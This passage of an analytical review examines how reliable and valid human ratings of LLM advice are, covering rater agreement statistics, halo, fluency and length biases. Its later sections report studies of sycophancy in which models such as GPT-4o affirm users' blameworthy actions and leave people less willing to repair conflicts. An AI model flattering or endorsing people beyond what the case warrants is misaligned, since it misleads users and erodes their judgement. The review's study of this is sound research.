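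An ICC also depends on what the raters are comparing. Badawi and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating their ICCs, so the ICCs measure agreement about which model is better in general. Raters could agree on that and still disagree about which reply suits a particular person. The claim that LLMs give better advice than top-voted answers requires only general agreement, which isn't enough to judge which reply would have helped the 31-year-old.

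### Finding out where the disagreement comes from

Alpha and the ICC each reduce disagreement to one number. Generalisability theory divides the variation in scores among several causes, such as the source, the post, the rater and their combinations. A "decision study" then uses the results to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or posts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that LLMs recommend, notes that the ICC is a special case of this theory.

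In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), people rated the emojis that LLMs chose for 290 sentences. The model accounted for 0.7 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 22.1 per cent for the annotator and 18.8 per cent for the sentence. With a panel of three annotators, leaving out one person could change which model came first, and Claude 3 Haiku moved between first and last place. The scores would need 27 annotators to reach the usual reliability standard of 0.8, and with only three they would fall short however many sentences were rated.

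GPT-4o's advice differs from Reddit's far more than two models' choices of emoji differ from each other, so the source should explain more of the variation in Kumar and colleagues' data. Trained raters with a narrower task can also be much more reliable. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 for human markers with two writing tasks and two raters, against 0.71 for AI markers. A generalisability study of the advice rankings would show whether their reliability is closer to that of the emoji ratings or the writing scores.

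A many-facet Rasch model looks at individual raters and statements as well. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the standard form, which predicts how likely a rater is to choose one point on a scale over the point below it:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

In a study of advice, θ would be the quality of the reply, δ how hard it is to score well on the statement, α the severity of the rater (unrelated to Krippendorff's α), and τ the difficulty of moving from point k − 1 to point k. If the terms other than α add up to 1, the odds of the higher mark are about 4.5 to 1 with a lenient rater (α = −0.5) and 1.6 to 1 with a harsh one (α = 0.5).

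Differences in raters' severity can change which system ranks first. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed marks that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles from 19 sources. The raw averages put a T5 model ahead of the other AI systems. After they corrected for the raters' severity and their use of the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two models had been marked by severe raters. The new order is tentative, because the researchers had to fit their statistical model to each source separately, which makes the results harder to compare. They call their analysis a proof of concept.

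Kumar and colleagues' raters each judged all four sources, so a harsh rater would have marked all four down and hardly affected their order. A Rasch analysis would therefore be less useful for correcting harshness than for finding raters whose marks fit no common pattern, or statements that people read in different ways. It needs raters who judged some of the same posts, and about six people judged each post, which provides some overlap. But standard versions assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone. That assumption would fail if a rater disliked bold headings and was harsh only with the replies that had them, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls it potentially unrealistic.

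Researchers have recently applied these methods to LLM raters too. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and LLM raters of summaries, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits LLM essay markers for severity and for the halo effect, in which one favourable impression spreads to separate qualities. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLMs rate social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on the item about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758) but did not use the points on its scale in a sensible order, a fault that an agreement coefficient alone would not have shown.

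### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Better-qualified raters don't necessarily agree more. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with mental health problems and collected a response to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each one. They had a detailed description of every point on each scale and first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

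The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI to 0.295 for active listening. Pooled over all eight qualities, it was 0.269, so roughly a quarter of the variation reflected differences between the responses. Jafari and colleagues consider an ICC below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four of the eight qualities, including empathy and both measures of harm.

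Raters disagreed more where mistakes could do the most damage. On responses that might support suicidal thoughts, the average deviation between raters was 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 on responses to people with ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories for disagreement, but their figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The differences between categories are modest on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed responses, including the top six, concerned suicide or self-harm.

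Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on the limits of an AI. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a response had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, to earn a high mark. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

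The interviews also showed broader differences. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would then seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Rater C stressed culture and the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different and defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their marks represents none of them.

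That conclusion is plausible for the limits of an AI, where the two standards are explicit and incompatible, but less secure elsewhere. People can find principled reasons for their marks afterwards, and nobody rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. Rater C's high marks for harm mean that this psychiatrist saw the least danger, because the rubric gives a 5 to a response with no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues misread those marks as a sign that Rater C saw the most.

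Raters of everyday advice may agree more than these psychiatrists did. All 360 responses the psychiatrists rated came from capable LLMs, and most got good marks. The ICC tends to be low when the things rated are similar, and a one-line Reddit comment and a five-step plan are easier to tell apart. The ICC that Jafari and colleagues used also counts it as disagreement when one rater is harsher than another, a difference that rankings remove. But Kumar and colleagues' raters had no joint training and came from several occupations, which could reduce agreement. As Rater B remarked, each rater has to imagine who will receive the response, and may imagine a different person.

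### What more raters can and cannot fix

Averaging over several raters makes a score more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the improvement, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Posts on r/getdisciplined had about 6.4 raters each. If these raters had agreed only as well as the psychiatrists, with an r between 0.087 and 0.295, their average rankings would have had a reliability between 0.38 and 0.73. Reaching 0.8 would take 10 raters per post if r were 0.295 and 42 if it were 0.087. These figures are only illustrative because the psychiatrists were doing a different task, but they suggest caution about which answer won on any single post. The overall comparison between models and humans is much more secure because it draws on all 322 rankings.

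The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If the panel contains two camps, adding raters makes the average more stable, but it still blends the two camps' views.

Schools and exam boards have used comparative judgement to mark work. Teachers look at two pieces at a time and decide which is better, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry converts many of these decisions into a scale of marks. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher who developed an adaptive version, argued that comparing work is easier than marking it, and that a harsh judge and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. In trials of his method, reported reliabilities were above 0.9.

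Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam board Cambridge Assessment, later showed that the adaptive method inflates this figure. The software pairs pieces of work that have done about equally well so far. A piece that wins early by luck then meets other early winners, and the model scores its later results as those of a strong competitor. This spreads out the estimated marks, and the reliability formula treats the spread as real differences in quality. In Bramley's simulations, even random decisions could appear reliable. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem because their raters always ranked the same four sources.

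High consistency can mislead even when nobody has inflated it. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), LLMs rated people's symptoms from conversations. Each LLM's ratings of different symptoms were consistent with each other, but the most consistent LLMs were no better at identifying depression (the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.02). A rater can be consistent because it applies one mistaken impression to every symptom. Accuracy was more strongly correlated (0.71) with how stable an LLM's ratings were when the researchers reworded the instructions, so some reliability checks are informative about validity.

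Agreement between people has a similar limit. A rater's mark combines the reply's merit, any bias that all raters share, and that rater's own error. Suppose two replies give equally good advice, but only one has tidy headings, and every rater adds half a point for them. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they will typically shift a reply's average by about 0.6 points with six raters. With 161 raters, the shift falls to about 0.12 points, but the tidy reply keeps its extra half point. The shared preference even raises the ICC, because the half point enters the calculation as a real difference between the replies.

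## Length, fluency and polish

According to premise 2, raters respond to the merit of advice and not to its presentation. For a century, psychologists have been finding reasons to doubt this about ratings in general. Most of their experiments used lectures, essays or reports on employees rather than advice, and some famous results now look weaker than they first did. Still, the experiments suggest several ways the presentation of GPT-4o's replies could have raised its ratings.

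### How one impression spreads

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the marks that army officers gave their men. The officers had to judge each quality separately, yet marks for physique correlated .31 with marks for intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities. He concluded that each officer formed a general view of a man as good or poor and let that view influence every mark. He called this effect a halo.

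Fit soldiers may really make better leaders, though, so the correlations alone prove little. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem by having 118 students rate the same man, a lecturer with a foreign accent. Each student watched one of two filmed interviews, one in which he was warm and one in which he was cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

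Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect in ratings of LLM text. To check that raters were paying attention, they sometimes showed them a reply that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these replies down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although pairing a reply with the wrong prompt doesn't make its statements false.

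A rater who liked GPT-4o's opening praise may also have rated its answer higher for clarity and thoroughness. If so, GPT-4o's lead on nearly all of Kumar and colleagues' six statements is weaker evidence than independent leads would be. It is still some evidence, because good qualities tend to go together. Kevin Murphy and colleagues reviewed research on this halo effect in 1993 and concluded that correlated ratings are a poor sign of error, since researchers can rarely tell how closely the real qualities are related.

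### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands something. Familiar and true statements tend to be easy to take in, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They can misjudge a statement when the ease comes from something else, such as legible print.

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy ones true slightly more often than chance, but did not do so for the hard ones. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer gave 71 Stanford students application essays for graduate school, some of which he had rewritten with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The students were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had more elaborate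 wording.

Readers can make allowances when a text is hard to read for an obvious reason. When Oppenheimer printed a text with too little toner, readers seemed to blame the printer and thought no less of the author. A rater who sees "ppl" in a Reddit comment may attribute it to typing on a phone. Jochim Hansen and colleagues found in 2008 that easy print made a statement seem truer only when the statements before it had been harder to read. Kumar and colleagues' raters read four replies in a row, so they had plenty of contrast.

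Psychologists had reported that an ugly font makes people think more carefully and solve more trick questions. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. A messy comment is therefore less appealing, and readers probably don't make up for that by reading it more carefully.

LLM text seems easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and judged the human one more readable only about 30 per cent of the time. But the usual readability formulas, which count syllables and words per sentence, can give the opposite result. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) put 100 patients' questions to GPT-4o. Its answers averaged 477 words against the physicians' 194, and scored 45.8 for reading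 ease against 51.9 (higher is easier). The two studies used different texts, but together they suggest that the polish of LLM prose comes less from short words than from things the formulas don't measure, such as clean grammar and a clear order.

### Dr Fox

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. They had coached him to use double-talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver the lecture with charm and jokes. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard it, and another 44 people in education and mental health watched a recording. Most of their comments were favourable, and one person claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

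The experiment had no comparison lecture, so it could not show how much the delivery contributed to the ratings. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new students in 2014 and again got high ratings. But when they also asked about learning, the students said they had learned nothing. They had apparently enjoyed the lecture without being fooled by it. Raters might likewise give a pleasant reply high marks without thinking it would help, which is one reason to ask them what they think a reply would achieve, as Kumar and colleagues did when they asked about effectiveness.

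Later experiments varied content and delivery separately. Herbert Marsh and John Ware reported in 1982 that when students knew before the lecture that they would be paid for correct answers on a test, a lively manner raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm. Fuller content raised those students' ratings of his knowledge and clarity. The people who ranked the Reddit replies, however, earned the same whether or not they noticed that a plan wouldn't work.

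### Longer texts, higher marks

In 2005 Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that he could guess the marks of the sample essays published for the SAT, an American college admissions test, from across the room. He said that length alone would give the right mark over 90 per cent of the time. But the College Board had chosen those samples to illustrate each mark, and its researchers later found a weaker link in a large set of ordinary essays, where word count accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the variation in marks. Bias doesn't explain all of that link, because students who write well also tend to write more in 25 minutes.

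In a 1984 experiment on persuasion, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Some students believed they might have to take the exam, while others believed it was ten years away. Those who thought it was ten years away found nine arguments more convincing than three, even if the arguments were weak. Those who might have to take it found nine weak arguments less convincing than three. By analogy, five suggestions might impress a rater more than one, whatever their quality, while the 31-year-old himself might be quicker to spot the ones he could never carry out.

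Length also predicts people's ratings of LLM replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, each of whom had scored several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, and no other feature measured had a stronger link with ratings. The participants had earlier said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, but length was not one of them. Those who complained in written comments that replies were too long gave length less weight, so people have some insight into their own taste. But half the replies were under about 60 words, and an extra sentence in an answer that short often adds something useful. GPT-4o's much longer replies on r/getdisciplined may contain more padding.

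### Errors behind good prose

A preference for long or fluent text does the most harm when those qualities hide mistakes. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by giving LLMs hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the replies' quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

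The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They also reported more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious replies were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at .68. Hosking and colleagues admit that the causation could go in either direction, because a good answer may sound more assured. The missed errors are stronger evidence that an assertive tone misleads raters, though the researchers who counted the errors were hoping for a particular result.

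For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, which differed in length, quality of English and number of deliberate mistakes. They corrected the answers by hand where needed. One flawed answer, to a question about stress, recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings.

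These workers gave answers of about 100 words with several major errors a rating of 1025, and correct answers of about 50 words a rating of 970. By the Elo formula, the longer answer would win about 58 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Asking the workers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language barely helped. They gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy score as short correct ones. Some of them may have read carelessly, since they could submit a choice after 20 seconds. That would make the result less informative about careful readers, but anyone who pays people online for their opinions faces the same problem.

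In one test, 300 people without medical expertise read answers to health questions, some from a doctor on an online platform and some from an LLM. Physicians had sorted the LLM's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants rated the LLM's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctor's, and its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctor's. They were also inclined to follow the inaccurate answers, including potentially harmful advice and advice to seek care they didn't need.

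The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from the LLM, and they were about as ready to act on the doctor's answers as on the LLM's. They seem to have trusted any answer that looked competent, rather than having a special faith in AI. They may also have noticed some of the difference in accuracy, since only the accurate LLM answers clearly beat the doctor's.

### What voters reward

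Companies that build LLMs collect many human choices between pairs of replies, partly to train their models, and researchers have begun to study which features make a reply more likely to be chosen. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven collections of these choices without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two replies into a few recurring features, and had an LLM describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

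On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, another collection of ratings, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, though an estimated 18 per cent of raters preferred paragraphs. In a third collection, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, which is consistent with what Hosking and colleagues found about assertiveness.

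Other preferences have more to do with the quality of the advice. In Community Alignment, people preferred practical steps to abstract advice about mindset by 17 points. Reddit's voters, however, favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 points, and favoured slang by 7. So a panel that prefers GPT-4o to a top-voted answer may partly be disagreeing with Reddit's voters about how advice should sound. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. They also excluded questions with an objectively correct answer, so their data are more like everyday advice but provide little evidence of how readers treat errors.

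The effects can be much smaller elsewhere. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from a French government website that works like LMArena. After they adjusted for which model wrote each reply and for the reply's other measured features, one standard deviation more bold type went with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, enough to raise a reply's chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 per cent. A more varied vocabulary, which readers can notice only by reading, had a somewhat larger effect, equivalent to a rise to 53.9 per cent. Readability scores hardly mattered.

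Differences of this size could not on their own produce a lead as clear as the one the models had over the human comments. But both replies on the French site came from chatbots, whose answers are much closer in polish than GPT-4o's numbered plan and a single line without capitals. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing when the gap in polish is that large.

### When experts see past polish

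Kumar and colleagues' raters advise people for a living, which might make them less susceptible to polish. The best test is to give professionals and lay people the same texts.

Wu and Aji also had 20 experts, people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, compare the answers. Unlike the crowdworkers, they rated short correct answers (1029) above long ones with major errors (892), a gap that means the correct answer would win about 69 per cent of the time. But length still influenced them. They rated short correct answers about the same as long ones with several minor errors (1024), as if fifty extra words made up for three small mistakes. The figures are rough, because the experts judged only 200 pairs across all 12 versions. They were experts only in the sense of being well educated, with no special knowledge of the questions. Their advantage may have come from taking more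 care, as they spent about two minutes on each pair.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a much wider split between trained writers and general readers over fiction and literary non-fiction. They asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers to compare short passages by people and by LLMs, all imitating well-known authors. When the LLMs worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, with odds of nearly eight to one on writing quality, while the general readers preferred the LLMs' passages. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers.

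The writers had produced the human passages, though nobody judged their own, and they tended to reject passages that detection software classified as AI. They may have been objecting to clichés, which are a real fault in literary prose, or to anything that sounded like a chatbot. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the clichés largely disappeared and the writers came to prefer its passages too, though by a smaller margin than the general readers. The writers' training had made them better judges of style, which is a large part of what makes fiction good, but a careers adviser needs a different skill, the ability to notice when a well-written plan won't work.

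The physicians in the medical test had that skill, at least when asked to judge accuracy, since physicians picked out the inaccurate answers. When they rated answers more generally, they behaved more like the lay readers. They too found the LLM's answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', and they rated the LLM's answers higher when they didn't know the source. This may have been a fair judgement of answers that were mostly good, but it suggests that experts who can spot errors don't always look for them.

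People also judge answers better when they can check them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging answers to research questions favoured longer ones, which had a win rate 21.4 points higher. But they penalised answers whose citations didn't match the list of references, which anyone can check by scrolling down. Programmers can check code by running it. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, only 39 per cent of the time. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues blamed a wordy, chatty style for the remaining preference for ChatGPT's answers.

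Raters can make few such checks on advice about self-discipline. They can't tell from a reference list, for example, that a morning routine will fail. Kumar and colleagues' raters also had little time, as their sessions allowed just over two and a half minutes for each reply, including all the ratings and rankings.

Familiarity is harder to assess. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that professional intuition deserves trust only if the work has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. A personal trainer who sees clients every week learns which plans they drop, but not what happens to clients who stop coming. Someone in human resources may recognize a bad job application at a glance but not know what would help a stranger get out of bed. Kumar and colleagues' raters included people from both professions. Their experience probably helped with some posts, but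 they had little chance to use it under the conditions of the task.

### When polish is a fair clue

It can still be reasonable to favour a long, well-written reply. People who write clearly have often thought carefully, and explaining a recommendation takes more words than stating it. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that fluency is a sound guide to truth as long as most of the statements people encounter are true. Even in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, replies in more complex language contained fewer factual errors.

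Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted their ranking of 116 models for style, which moved 36 of them by at least ten places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking was a better measure of ability. If voters' taste for style had been pure error, removing it should have improved the ranking. This isn't conclusive, because the benchmarks test different abilities from those used in conversation, but it counts against treating every point won by a longer answer as undeserved.

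How far polish misleads a reader depends on who is writing. Suppose that 70 per cent of polished human comments give sound advice and only 40 per cent of scruffy ones do. A reader who goes by polish will usually choose well. If an LLM polishes everything and gives sound advice 55 per cent of the time, that reader will overrate it, expecting 70 per cent, but will still be right to prefer it to a scruffy comment. If the LLM's advice were sound only 30 per cent of the time, the reader would be wrong to prefer it. A bias towards polish can therefore exaggerate the models' lead without creating it, and the models that Kumar and colleagues tested are much more capable than those used in the 2023 experiments.

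The top-voted answer complicates the calculation, because Reddit's readers could also see the missing capitals in the fitness-instructor reply and still voted it to the top. Something else about it must have appealed to them, perhaps the idea itself, though a good joke can also win votes on Reddit.

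## Warmth and agreement with the advice-seeker

Raters may have liked GPT-4o's reply to the 31-year-old for its kindness as well as its length and tidy headings. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the reply gave hard advice in a friendly way or simply told the person they were right.

### Four ways to be kind

Suppose a man promised to help his sister move house, then stayed in bed and told her he was ill. She had to hire a van and a driver. He asks an online forum how to become more reliable, and four people reply:

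- Warm tone: "Glad you posted this. Ring her today, tell her you weren't ill, and offer to pay for the van."
- Validation of feelings: "Of course you're ashamed, and it makes sense that you're dreading talking to her."
- Flattery: "Hardly anyone is this honest with themselves. You're obviously a wonderful brother."
- Endorsement of what he did: "You needed the rest, and you were right to put yourself first."

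The warm reply still asks the man to do something he will hate. The second commenter treats his shame as natural without excusing the lie. Neither kind of reply is necessarily a fault, but whether such kindness makes advice better depends on what it does for him. Flattery is a fault because he hasn't earned the praise, while endorsement is a fault only when the person was in the wrong. If the man had been ill, he would deserve to hear that he had nothing to apologise for. Sycophancy means affirming people's actions or views more than the case warrants, and the last reply is a clear example.

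The categories can overlap. "You're right to be furious with her" both accepts a feeling and takes a side. Researchers also define them differently. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats excessive praise as an explicit form of sycophancy, and validating people or accepting their account of a situation as implicit forms. ELEPHANT, a set of tests for sycophancy, also counts validation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran these tests on GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, and it validated the user in 78 per cent of its replies. Some of this validation is probably ordinary sympathy, so a high sycophancy score doesn't always mean bad advice.

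### Eleven models and Reddit's verdict

Endorsement is the easiest of the four to check, because people often agree about who was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often LLMs approve of what people have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of texts:

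- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work

Reddit readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 conflicts. An LLM sorted the models' replies by whether they affirmed the poster's action. A reply could count as affirmation even if it contradicted the poster, such as "You did what's right for you" in response to someone who writes that they think they did something wrong.

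On the requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39 per cent of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the Reddit conflicts and affirmed 47 per cent of the harmful acts. Overall, the paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Since 49 is the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, it is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit conflicts because the human rate there was zero by design.

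That design also meant that the models could err only by being too kind. The rates leave out replies that took no side, and on the requests for advice the median model took a side in only 885 cases. The result held when Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of crowdworkers instead of Reddit's readers, who may be unusually severe. Even so, half is a high rate of siding with people whom a crowd has blamed.

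### What endorsement did to people

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. In each case, Reddit's readers had blamed the poster, while GPT-4o's reply had endorsed the poster's behaviour. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit's readers, and then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic and endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

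Afterwards, participants rated themselves and the reply on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points.

| | Study 2a (804 people, imagined conflict) | Study 2b (801 people, imagined conflict) | Study 3 (800 people, real conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
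| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies made people feel 25 to 62 per cent more in the right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. Half of the people the model endorsed apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with three-quarters of the others. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In studies 2a and 3, they also reported 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the model's ability, 6 to 9 per cent more in its integrity, and a 13 per cent higher likelihood of using it again.

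The sycophantic replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view, which may be one reason they changed participants' minds. Participants still often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People rated the reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their minds just as much.

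The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret than those for imagined ones, because nobody knew who was at fault. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. But the chatbot had instructions to take their side, so their extra confidence had little to do with the facts. People rated advice higher when it had made them more confident without good reason, which is strong evidence against using ratings to measure how good advice is.

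### A friendly tone without agreement

Sycophantic replies are usually friendly too, so Study 2a tested whether tone alone might have produced these effects. Participants read either an endorsement or a criticism, written in either a warm, informal, human-sounding style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict, and it didn't change the effect of sycophancy on either.

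Style by itself also had no significant effect on the quality ratings. Emotional support raised ratings in Feng's experiment, but it came as a separate step before the advice, while the warm style in study 2a mostly changed how the same verdict was phrased. Study 2a could also have missed a small effect, because its margin of error was about a third of a point for the effect of sycophancy on quality and probably similar for style.

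The only significant result for style was that sycophancy raised trust in the model's integrity less when the reply was warm. Perhaps some people became suspicious of an adviser who was both friendly and approving, but the result only just reached significance.

Study 2a had no neutral verdict between endorsement and criticism. Cheng and colleagues left neutral replies out of all their experiments because people often took them as approval. The higher ratings for sycophantic replies could therefore reflect a liking for endorsement, a dislike of criticism, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that can separate these explanations by comparing an AI that supports people's views, one that presents several perspectives and one that challenges them, all with the same instructions on tone.

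Naveed and Fain's results suggest that a dislike of being challenged affects people's ratings more than a liking for sycophancy. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary version with no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one.

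In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent. So people liked the most reliable version least, but they didn't like the strongly sycophantic version more than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with people most of the time, which may be why more sycophancy didn't increase their approval. Naveed and Fain did not hold tone constant, so they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

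### Pleasing the poster and still coming first

Kumar and colleagues asked their raters how much they agreed with the statement "The response feels more focused on pleasing the individual than offering objective guidance." In the follow-up on 20 newer posts, which three co-authors rated, GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.03 on a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4. The top-voted answers averaged 3.45 and the 90th-percentile comments 3.28. The co-authors on balance agreed that GPT-4o's replies focused more on pleasing the individual than on offering objective guidance, but they still ranked those replies first.

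The main study showed the same pattern, with GPT-5 scoring slightly lower than GPT-4o for pleasing. Kumar and colleagues write that raters scored the LLMs higher on all six qualities, but a higher score on the statement about pleasing is a criticism.

The raters may have noticed that the AI replies were too eager to please and still preferred them for other merits. In the follow-up, GPT-4o scored higher than the top-voted answers for being clear and thorough (6.35 against 4.62) and for fitting the person's situation (5.92 against 5.00). A rater can reasonably prefer an overeager reply with a workable plan to a blunt reply without one.

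Alternatively, raters' general good impression of a reply may have outweighed its fault, as in the halo effect. A simple halo effect would have led them to deny that a reply they liked was too eager to please, and they didn't deny it. But people who like a reply sometimes give it high marks on every statement, including one meant as a criticism. That is unlikely in the follow-up, because the raters belonged to the team that had written the statement, and they gave GPT-4o much lower marks on it than for being supportive and respectful (6.57). The paid raters in the main study had less reason to be careful.

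A rater could also mark a reply as too eager to please but not take this into account when ranking the four replies. The released data could help to settle whether this happened. If raters did weigh the fault, the GPT-4o replies with the highest scores for pleasing should have ranked lower than others that seemed equally clear and effective.

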